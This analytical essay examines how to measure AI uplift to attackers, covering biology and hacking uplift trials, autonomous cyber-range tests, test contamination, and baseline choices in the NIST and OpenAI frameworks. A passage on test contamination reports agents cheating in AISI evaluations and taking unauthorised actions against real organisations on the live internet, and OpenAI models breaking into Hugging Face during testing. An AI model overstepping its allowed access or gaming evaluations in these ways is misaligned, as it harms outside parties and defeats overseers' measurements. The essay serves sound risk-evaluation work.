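Anthropic goes furthest, concluding that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state-backed groups and other attackers, because both can use the same models. This is probably too strong. The company chose its most notable cases, so readers cannot tell from its report how many unskilled people tried something similar and failed. In the cases it chose, people usually still picked the targets, reviewed the work and turned the results into money. Some had also built their own attack scaffolds, which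 takes skill, although others used free ones.

An older argument for expecting weaker operators to matter more comes from Sandberg and Nelson (2020). *Who Should We Fear More* models biological attacks as chains of steps to compare the risk from a few powerful actors with the risk from many weak ones. In this model, when an attack requires many steps, the culprit is likely to be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps shrinks, weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as the greater risk.

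A hypothetical six-step task shows how sharp the change can be. Ten experts succeed at each step 90% of the time, and a thousand amateurs succeed 20% of the time. If everyone tries once, about five experts and almost no amateurs complete all six steps. If a reliable agent does four of the steps for everyone, about eight experts and forty amateurs succeed. But the amateurs gain this much only if the agent does steps they could not do themselves. If the two remaining steps are the hardest, the amateurs may be no closer to succeeding than before.

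### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth to judge how much AI helped an attacker. Speed is how quickly an operation moves from one stage to the next, and scale is how many targets it covers. Depth is the least precisely defined of the three. It is roughly how far an operator can get into a victim's systems or into a technical problem. In the chain model, speed and scale mostly raise the number of attempts. Depth raises the chance of success at difficult steps and sometimes the harm from each success.

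Carlini and colleagues explain that a criminal used to have to choose between studying one valuable victim closely and treating a million victims identically, because close study took human time, so most people never faced a targeted attack. An agent that reads each victim's files and sets each demand accordingly can tailor attacks to some extent, even across a large number of victims.

Anthropic describes uplift both as a boost in capability and as how much more harm occurred with AI than without it. These can differ, since an extortionist who breaks into ten times as many companies but fails in every negotiation has gained capability and earned nothing. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, and in several of its most serious cases a person directed every step.

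### Distance to harm

CSIS suggests measuring a model's danger by how much closer it brings a particular actor to a specified harmful outcome. The actor's distance to harm consists of the steps and resources they still lack. Musheno pictures this distance as the gap between the top rung of a ladder and a gate. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be.

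In the extortion example, advice makes all six steps easier, but the novice still has to do them all. With the agent, the novice has to do only two. In other cases a model may barely narrow the gap, as when it writes propaganda for someone with no audience.

By this standard, an impressive skill is dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. The danger is significant when the skill lets new people cause that harm, or makes causing it much faster, more reliable, easier to conceal or possible on a larger scale. Musheno wants evaluators to report how much difference a model makes to a given actor, which human and physical steps remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

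The ladder suits outcomes that an attacker needs to reach only once, such as building a weapon. It fits repeated crime less well. An experienced extortion gang can already cause harm, so the ladder puts its distance to harm at zero and doesn't show that an agent might still multiply its victims by ten. The written definition covers this by mentioning speed and scale.

### Is the distinction overdrawn?

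There are good reasons to see an agent as one more tool in a long series. Advice was always partly execution. When GPT-4 drafted a phishing email in 2023, it completed part of the attack, and the person only had to send it. Criminals were also automating their work before language models. Hutchins and colleagues noted that attackers typically used an automated tool to pack malicious code into an ordinary-looking document, and self-spreading programs are older still.

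Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help either weak or strong attackers more, so it would also be wrong to assume that information helps novices and execution helps experts. In seven of their nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk, sometimes through more attacks and sometimes through better ones. They drew their estimates from the judgement of experts and of language models standing in for experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

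Carlini and colleagues expected in May 2025 that the best-resourced state hackers would gain little, because models were still worse than human experts at finding flaws. That expectation now looks wrong, since Anthropic reported in 2026 that suspected state-backed operators had used its models for both research and intrusion. Yet the Frontier Model Forum observes that developers' frameworks generally have no thresholds for what highly skilled, well-resourced attackers might do with AI.

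Older tools, though, followed fixed procedures. Ransomware encrypted everyone's files because it was impractical to write a program that worked out what each victim most wanted back or hidden. Even the intruders that Hutchins and colleagues describe, who had automated tools, typically needed "hands on the keyboard" once they were inside a network. An agent can take over some of that improvised work. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the change as a move from scripts to behaviour that adapts during an attack.

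A chatbot can write an extortion message, but a person still has to send it. A user who handles every step of twenty extortion attempts has to act on the chatbot's output up to 120 times, and has to understand each result well enough to know what to ask next. Advice and action may be hard to tell apart at any one step, but the difference can matter a great deal over a whole campaign.

Experts gain from both kinds of help, which is a reason to keep the two apart. An expert who already completes each of the six steps 90% of the time succeeds in 53% of attempts. An agent exactly as good as the expert leaves that rate unchanged, so a test of skill would show no uplift. But if the agent lets the expert run twenty attempts in the time two used to take, the average number of successes rises from about one to more than ten.

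## How each kind of uplift is measured

Researchers mostly measure information uplift by giving people an AI system, and execution uplift by having the system do a task on its own. In a *human uplift trial*, researchers compare how people with and without the AI system do on the same task. In an autonomous test, a model with tools tries to solve a hacking puzzle or break into a practice network. Neither design fully covers an unskilled criminal who directs a capable agent, and there is much less evidence about this case than about advice or agents working alone.

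### Two early trials

OpenAI and the US research organisation RAND published the best-known early trials in January 2024. Both trials concerned biological weapons and tested models from 2023.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists, all with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used GPT-4.

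With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy was 0.88 points higher on average and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 25 people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a large difference of about 0.8 standard deviations and usually misses much smaller ones. Unlike in the pre-release tests, GPT-4 saved no time, but the trial's questions took only 20 to 30 minutes each, which left little time to save.

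In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers. Each team wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet and a chatbot. Specialists in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to serve as the basis for an attack.

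Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added three teams, all with chatbots. Two knew little about biology or language models, and they produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around a model's refusals, produced the best. RAND attributed this to careful reading of academic papers. However, fewer judges scored that plan, and they used a procedure that was probably more generous. The comparison group had only four teams, so one unusual team could shift the result. One of the four used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario.

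Neither trial found a significant difference, yet RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time, while OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 might help experts find information. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND might have overstated its result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. His reason was that RAND had tested only the writing of plans. A small trial with no significant result gives little reassurance, especially when the potential harm is so large.

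### Novices in a laboratory

Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

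The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

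The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results suggest that AI helped modestly. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

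In terms of the chain model, AI seems to have helped most at a step where novices were already doing fairly well. It helped less with assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. People with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

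The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, or as an estimate for models with extra tools. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers are testing the wrong people, because experts will gain first and matter more. Experts did gain more than students in OpenAI's trial, which fits that view, but only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so expertise may not explain the gap.

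### Novices at a computer

Novices gained much more when all the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did one long coding or multi-step task under just one of these two conditions.

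Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The largest gain came on a task that involved writing a program to design pieces of DNA, where the average score was 17% without AI and 78% with it. AI made no clear difference on a long virology design problem, but the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of what AI would otherwise have contributed.

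The models often did better alone than novices did with them. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored about 60% by itself, while novices with access to several models scored 42%. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. The trial therefore measured both how well people used AI in 2025 and what AI could offer them. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

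The trials in biology also differed in what they let participants use:

| Trial | AI help | Time allowed | Refusals and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions, 100 experts and students | GPT-4 without tools | One session of up to 5 hours | Refusals off for experts only |
| Attack plans, 15 teams | One of two chatbots | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks for the main teams | On |
| Laboratory work, 153 novices | Models from three companies | 39 four-hour sessions | Safety classifiers off |
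| Computer-based problems, 57 novices | Several models and a research agent | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | On |

When safeguards are on, a trial measures the safeguards and the model together. One of RAND's chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. In the computer-based trial, by contrast, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. A count of blocked requests would be stronger evidence, but this suggests that refusals did little to lower the results.

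Developers have also run small trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several, including two by Anthropic that found no clear uplift. One, published in 2024, involved 30 experts, and the other, published in 2025, involved eight people in a laboratory. In another trial, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 improved participants' performance by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. Developers have to make such decisions before release, but a trial on the scale of the laboratory study takes months.

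### Trials in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps hackers below expert level. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the randomised trial, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI.

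RAND soon had to qualify that finding. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared agents with humans. They concluded that the AI systems of April 2026, only three months after the trial ended, made hacking abilities far more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Comparing agents with humans is a different experiment from giving agents to half of a group of novices, so the two results do not directly show how much better a novice now does.

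Slow trials have this problem in any fast-moving field, and AI's hacking ability is improving very fast. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them, and tracks the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models have since exceeded that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would roughly double during a five-month trial.

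The abilities under test also spread quickly. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent models that anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A criminal may therefore be able to run a similar model privately by the time researchers publish a trial of a commercial one.

There is some evidence about less skilled people working with agents, but it doesn't come from randomised trials. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports data on 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents, in a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a security training company. Experienced teams with agents were considerably more productive than comparable teams without them, but less skilled teams with agents did worse than those without. The teams that used agents may have differed from the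 others in ways unrelated to AI, so this is only weak evidence of the agents' effect.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), a case study, suggests that an agent framework lowers the barrier to entry by giving novices an overview, structure and guidance, though it also creates problems of trust and dependency. This finding and the laboratory trial's could both be right, since beginners in the trial also got further with AI, even though they were no more likely to finish.

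### Leaving the model alone

Autonomous tests are much quicker because they need no volunteers. The simplest are *capture-the-flag* challenges, which hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security weakness. A model solves the challenge if it produces the flag. In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent more than 100 of these challenges, ranging from high-school to professional level, and it did about as well as the company's earlier models.

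OpenAI scored the challenges by the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts scores 72% if its attempts are independent. This measure suits an attacker who can fail in private and try again, such as someone looking for a flaw in software on their own machine. It overstates how well a model would do against a network where the first failure could set off an alarm.

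A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which a model or a person attempts a multi-step attack. ChatGPT agent had similar results on the online-retailer range and on a second, easier range with only two machines. It failed both without help and when given a rough plan, but usually succeeded when given partial solution code.

OpenAI used these three levels of help to measure the model, but we can also use them to infer how much skill an operator would need. A rough plan is about what a well-read amateur could provide, while only someone who already knew how to carry out much of the attack could provide partial solution code. On this evidence, the July 2025 agent could save an expert some work but could not make up for a novice's lack of skill.

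Partial progress can show whether a model is getting close to succeeding. When given a rough plan, the models reliably found a login page and the credentials for it, but then failed to find a way to run their own commands on the server. But partial scores are easy to misread. ChatGPT agent identified one username more often than the other models, probably by guessing it rather than breaking into the machine that stored it. OpenAI also left some necessary steps out of the partial scores because it could not easily detect them.

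By spring 2026 the best models could sometimes finish much longer attacks. On AISI's 32-step range, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a version saved later in the model's development did so in 6 of 10 in May. With only ten attempts each, the newer version would do at least that much better by chance almost one time in five, even if the two were equally good.

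If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about 96% reliability per step to complete the attack 30% of the time, and about 98% to complete it 60% of the time. Small gains in reliability can therefore produce a sudden jump in completed attacks, and a model that always fails a long range may be closer to succeeding than its score implies.

Range results can overstate the danger. OpenAI does not mention anyone defending its simulated networks, whereas a real company might notice an intruder and shut them out. Developers also often test a *helpful-only model*, which is trained or configured not to refuse. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but a criminal using the commercial product has to get past refusals, filters and account bans. OpenAI's retailer range also covers only the middle of a data-extortion attack, so the model does not have to choose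 a victim who will pay, set a demand or negotiate.

The same tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI calls its results lower bounds, because a better scaffold or better instructions might get more out of the model. AISI argues that tests of agents need to account for how much computing power the agents may use, because agents can do more with more of it. Its estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). An attacker who expects a large ransom might pay for more.

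### When the answers are online

A model that can browse may find the answer to a test question on the web. OpenAI calls this contamination, because it raises the score without showing the ability the test was meant to measure. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 public hacking challenges by itself, and solutions to 30 of the others are online. If it finds all 30, it scores 70%, but it would solve only about 40% of new challenges of the same difficulty.

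A model that can browse may find a test's answers online. OpenAI dealt with this in its hacking challenges by concentrating on results without browsing. On a set of questions about laboratory protocols, it worked harder to remove contaminated answers, and o3's score with browsing fell below the 43% OpenAI had reported earlier. A few participants in the computer-based biology trial also found some of their questions posted online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one set of questions and asked participants not to look at the answers to another.

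Switching browsing off makes a test less realistic, because a real operator's agent would be able to browse. To measure search ability itself, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten questions that mainly required finding information in obscure publications. The agent answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5.

Whether looking up an answer counts as cheating depends on what the test is supposed to represent. If a public challenge stands in for a flaw that nobody has discovered, finding a published solution doesn't show that the model could discover such a flaw. But searching for instructions is fair when the test represents an attack on a known flaw in software the victim never updated, because a real attacker would do the same. The cleanest approach is probably to write new problems, keep them private and let the model browse, although good problems take experts a long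 time to write.

Tests that give models internet access can also affect people and organisations outside the test. AISI reported on 21 July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A week later, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test. AISI had run a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

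Evaluators now have good reason to isolate their tests from the internet. But an isolated test gives the agent fewer resources than a criminal would, so safer testing may make the measurement less realistic.

### An unskilled operator with a capable agent

It is still unclear how far a mediocre extortionist would get by supervising a good agent, because trials have mostly given people a model to consult, and autonomous tests involve no person. The biology results suggest that an agent's score on its own is not the least an operator could achieve with it, since novices often did worse than the models they were using.

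People can also improve on what a model does alone. On one set of difficult academic questions, novices with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Whether a person helps probably depends on the task and on whether they can tell when the agent has gone wrong. Spotting an agent's errors is a different skill from doing the work, so tests of an operator's own hacking skill may predict it poorly.

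*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live 24-hour event in which 41 competitors worked with an AI assistant while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. This design lets researchers compare people who have AI help with agents that have no human help. To measure uplift for weak operators, researchers would also need to recruit people with little skill and randomly assign them an agent, a chatbot or neither.

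Such a trial would have to measure the number of completed attacks as well as the success rate. Suppose an agent completes 10 of 20 practice attacks when working alone, but only six when a novice keeps interfering. By success rate, the novice has made the agent worse. But if the novice can supervise ten agents at once and each completes six attacks, the novice completes 60 in the time it took to complete six with one agent.

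## Whether a search engine is still the right baseline

An uplift figure measures how much better people do with an AI system than with some baseline, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the system. In 2023 the usual baseline was a web search. The argument was that a chatbot adds no risk if it only tells a malicious person what they could find with a search engine.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, built this comparison into its safety levels. The models that required stricter protection included those that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a non-AI baseline, such as search engines or textbooks. Researchers made much the same comparison in experiments where the control groups had only the internet.

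The argument works well for a single fact that takes one search to find, but less well for information scattered across forty papers, which is public but might take a month to assemble. So even for chatbots, asking whether something was online was a rough substitute for asking whether a given user would have found it, understood it and used it.

### Marginal risk in six steps

In February 2024 the comparison became a general method. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examined open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. It defined *marginal risk* as the extent to which these models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An earlier policy brief made both comparisons, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*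 (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI.

The method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the new risk.
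6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, but they didn't conclude that the six were wrong.

They also worked through two cases and reached opposite results. The first was finding software flaws automatically. Hackers had long had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, so they judged the marginal risk low.

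The second case was fake sexual images of real people, where they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with cruder methods. But people could train an open image model further to depict a particular person and then share the model with others, who needed far less skill to use it than they would have needed with Photoshop.

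Those image models provided execution uplift without teaching anyone a secret. The marginal-risk method is therefore broader than the argument about search engines, although the two are easy to confuse. An analyst could have used the method in 2024 to count what a model does as well as what it tells people.

The result on software flaws has held up less well. It depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The second assumption looks doubtful now that models can finish a 32-step attack on a practice network, though it isn't plainly false, because defenders have gained too. CSIS notes that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, and that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more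 than 17,000 logged events within hours of its break-in rather than days. Because the assumptions were written down, anyone revisiting the 2024 judgement can check them.

### When the model does the work

A search engine returns pages. It does not log in to a company's network, run a program or answer a victim's email.

Suppose an agent breaks into a small firm through a flaw that researchers published two years ago, using attack code from a public website and techniques from a free online course. Everything the agent needed to know could have been found with a search engine. By the search-engine argument, the agent provided no uplift, even if its operator had tried the same attack five times without AI and given up each time.

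Comparing outcomes is better than asking whether the information was available. The analyst asks how often the same operator would have completed the attack with a search engine and the same number of hours. This is harder to answer because, unlike availability, it depends on the operator's skill, patience and equipment, and the analyst has to make assumptions about all three.

Google has shown AI-written summaries above many of its search results since 2024, so someone who only searches the web may be using a language model without having chosen to. Researchers who want an internet-only control group can block these features, but then the group is unlike ordinary internet users, and the trial measures what AI adds to the older internet. If they allow the features, the baseline includes AI, and the trial measures what one model adds to the AI that everybody already has.

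### Which alternatives count

One solution is to fix the baseline at a particular date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline excludes ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022.

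Another approach is to include in the baseline whatever attackers have now. NIST's voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, second public draft, January 2025), do this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise recommends comparing a new open model with existing tools and with companies' closed models, but adds that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

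| Document | Baseline | Does it move? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Sources without AI, such as search engines and textbooks | Only as those sources improve |
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | Closed models, older technology or another stated reference point | Yes |
| NIST draft, 2025 | Tools attackers already have, including existing models | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025: biology and chemistry | Tools available in 2021 | No |
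| OpenAI, 2025: cybersecurity | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date | Unclear |
| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026 | Existing tools and closed models | Yes |

The baseline should also include ordinary automation software, at least for computer crime. NIST points out that attackers already automate parts of their work with conventional programs, and suggests looking for what a model offers beyond them. If a free scanner can already check ten thousand websites for a known flaw overnight, an agent adds little unless it can also work out what to do with the forty sites where the scanner found the flaw.

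None of these documents names a hired specialist or a criminal service as a baseline, which is odd, because a would-be extortionist who can't break into a network may be able to pay someone who can. NIST mentions groups that sell unknown software flaws or access to networks, but it lists them among the people who might misuse a model. OpenAI comes closer by requiring that a danger be "net new" before it is tracked. This means that the same kind of actor could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI by using existing tools and resources, which arguably include a hired hacker.

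The choice of baseline can determine whether an agent's measured uplift is positive or negative. In a hypothetical case, an operator using a new agent succeeds in 40% of attempts to break into a certain kind of company. The same person would succeed 5% of the time with a search engine, 30% with last year's model and 45% with a hired specialist. The agent's uplift could then be correctly reported as +35 percentage points over search, +10 over last year's model or −5 relative to the specialist.

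The last one is also misleading if the two kinds of help differ in cost. Suppose the specialist charges $10,000 per attempt and the agent costs $200. With $10,000, the operator can expect 0.45 successes from one attempt by the specialist or 20 from fifty attempts with the agent. A fair comparison holds the budget constant. OpenAI's "net new" test mentions cost, which is a good reason to prefer that test to a simple comparison of skill.

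Whether an operator can find a specialist to hire also matters. Most people who would like to extort a company probably don't know a competent criminal they can trust. If one operator in five could hire the specialist and the other four had only a search engine, their average success rate without the agent would be 13%, and the agent's average uplift would be 27 points. That average combines a small loss for the operator who could hire the specialist with a large gain for each of the other four.

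NIST applies the same reasoning to biology, where a model helps someone less if they could already make a known pathogen in a professional laboratory. A single baseline therefore won't suit every kind of operator.

### Small steps that add up

Analysts have good reason to count existing models and tools in the baseline. Without a baseline, they can blame AI for risks that existed before it. Kapoor and colleagues give the examples of a model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia and of phishing emails, which the same filters may catch whether a person or a model wrote them. Restricting a model in such cases burdens its legitimate users and barely inconveniences criminals. It may also distract from measures that would work better. NIST observes that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than the model does.

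But a baseline that includes last year's models rises with every release. Suppose an operator with a search engine has a 5% chance of success, and developers have agreed to add stronger safeguards whenever a model raises the chance by at least 10 percentage points over the baseline. Each of the next five releases adds 6 points, bringing the chance to 35%. No release reaches the 10-point trigger when compared with its predecessor, although together they add 30 points. If the baseline had stayed fixed at the search engine, the second release would have reached the trigger, with a gain of 12 points.

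This drift can happen without bad faith. If five different companies made the five releases, each could truthfully report that its own model added only 6 points, and no single company would be responsible for the full 30-point increase.

If the baseline is updated as open models improve, a closed model's measured uplift can also disappear after release. AISI recently found that open models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap stays the same, a model that gave hackers a large advantage in January might show almost no uplift by August, even though the model was just as capable and the hackers using it were just as dangerous.

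Fixed baselines can also mislead, by overstating the effect of a single release. Suppose a sixth company releases a model that also gives operators a 35% success rate. That is 30 percentage points higher than with search, but keeping the model off the market would achieve little while the fifth model remained available. A developer needs the fixed baseline to see how much danger AI has added in total, and so how seriously to take it, and the moving baseline to estimate roughly what would change if it held back its own model.

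It also matters whether anyone can withdraw the older model. Developers cannot recall copies of an open model, as Kapoor and colleagues stress, so it is reasonable to treat one as a permanent part of the background. But a company that runs its own previous model on its own servers could restrict it or switch it off. If the company counts that model as part of the existing risk, it treats the result of its own earlier decision as something it cannot change.

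Comparisons at release can miss later changes too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, to illustrate that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get round a model's refusals. The example also illustrates that further training can weaken the model's protections again. The paper proposes "explicit delta evaluation triggers", apparently rules that call for new tests after a large enough change. Such rules would help, but if they measure each change from the previous release, they will also miss five steps of 6 points.

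### When a rival has released the same thing

The more serious objection to a moving baseline is that a company can use another company's release to justify its own. Suppose two companies release equally capable agents in the same week, each giving the operator in the invented case a 40% chance of success. Each agent adds nothing when measured against the other. But with neither agent, the operator would have only a search engine and a 5% chance, so the two releases together raised the chance of success by 35 percentage points.

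OpenAI's framework has a clause for a version of this situation, under the heading "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. ("Critical" is its threshold for dangers of a new kind.) It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and three conditions apply:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
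- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a badly protected rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much good its own safeguards can do. Whether this justifies relaxing them depends on where malicious users go. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, split evenly between a careful company whose safeguards stop 95% and a careless one whose safeguards stop 50%. The careful company lets 25 through and the careless one 250, or 275 in total. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 51%, the total rises to 495. But if all 1,000 have already moved to the careless company, about 500 get through anyway, and relaxing makes almost no difference.

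The first condition is therefore the important one, and the hardest to check. Some malicious users will look for the product with the weakest safeguards, but others will use the one they already have or won't know that a competitor is more permissive. No company can observe how its rivals' customers would behave, and a company losing business to a less restrictive competitor has an obvious motive to assume that malicious users have already switched too.

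The third condition prevents the simplest race to the bottom. If every company followed it, the least protective company could not use the clause to weaken its protections further, because it would have no less protective rival to point to. But a single company without such a rule would let all the others weaken their protections to just above its level.

An outside critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the clause good but did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its competitors. The critic still preferred a public promise to the alternative, partly because the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. That seems a fair defence of the disclosure requirement, since a company under competitive pressure might well relax its safeguards with or without a clause, and outsiders are better off knowing. But disclosure does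 not show that the first condition has been met.

### How NIST and OpenAI settle it

NIST's revised draft adopts marginal risk, the "additional or novel" risk that a model introduces. The agency's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists a clearer emphasis on this approach among the main changes from the first draft of July 2024. Under the revised draft, developers should compare each threat with the tools attackers already have, then update the estimate as surrounding conditions change.

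The draft also uses older models as evidence, not only as a baseline to subtract. It calls them "proxy models", meaning systems already in use that resemble the one a company plans to build. If a weaker model already presents a misuse risk, NIST advises developers to prioritize measuring that risk in the new model. A crude marginal argument would instead use the existing model's danger to excuse the new one. NIST also recommends checking past predictions against how people later used comparable models.

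The draft's arithmetic for computer crime covers three of the four factors in the expected-harm formula: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes and how often those attacks succeed. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker can then do five days' work in four, which allows 25% more attacks and adds a quarter to the baseline risk. If data extortion cost its victims $8 billion a year (an invented figure), the model would add $2 billion.

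NIST cautions that the real effect could be smaller, because each extra target may be harder to break into, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals. The baseline in the example can also rise, because NIST suggests estimating it from the current costs of an activity. After a year, those costs include the damage done with the first model, so the baseline is $10 billion. A second model with the same proportional effect adds $2.5 billion, and a developer can again report an increase of 25%, even though annual losses have risen by more than half over two releases. In the draft, NIST advises keeping estimates up to date, which makes each one more accurate, but it does not advise adding up the increases from successive models.

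For biology and chemistry, OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, so a long series of small improvements since then would eventually cross the threshold. It also takes a moving baseline into account when it decides on safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that advises on releases, considers the risk already coming from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how well those companies protect those models.

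It is reasonable to use the two comparisons for different purposes, provided the second doesn't undo the first. But this leaves the threshold incomplete, because the 2021 date sets the starting point and not how large an increase from it is too much. As the same outside critic noted, it is unclear whether a model has to help 0.01% of novices create a weapon or all of them.

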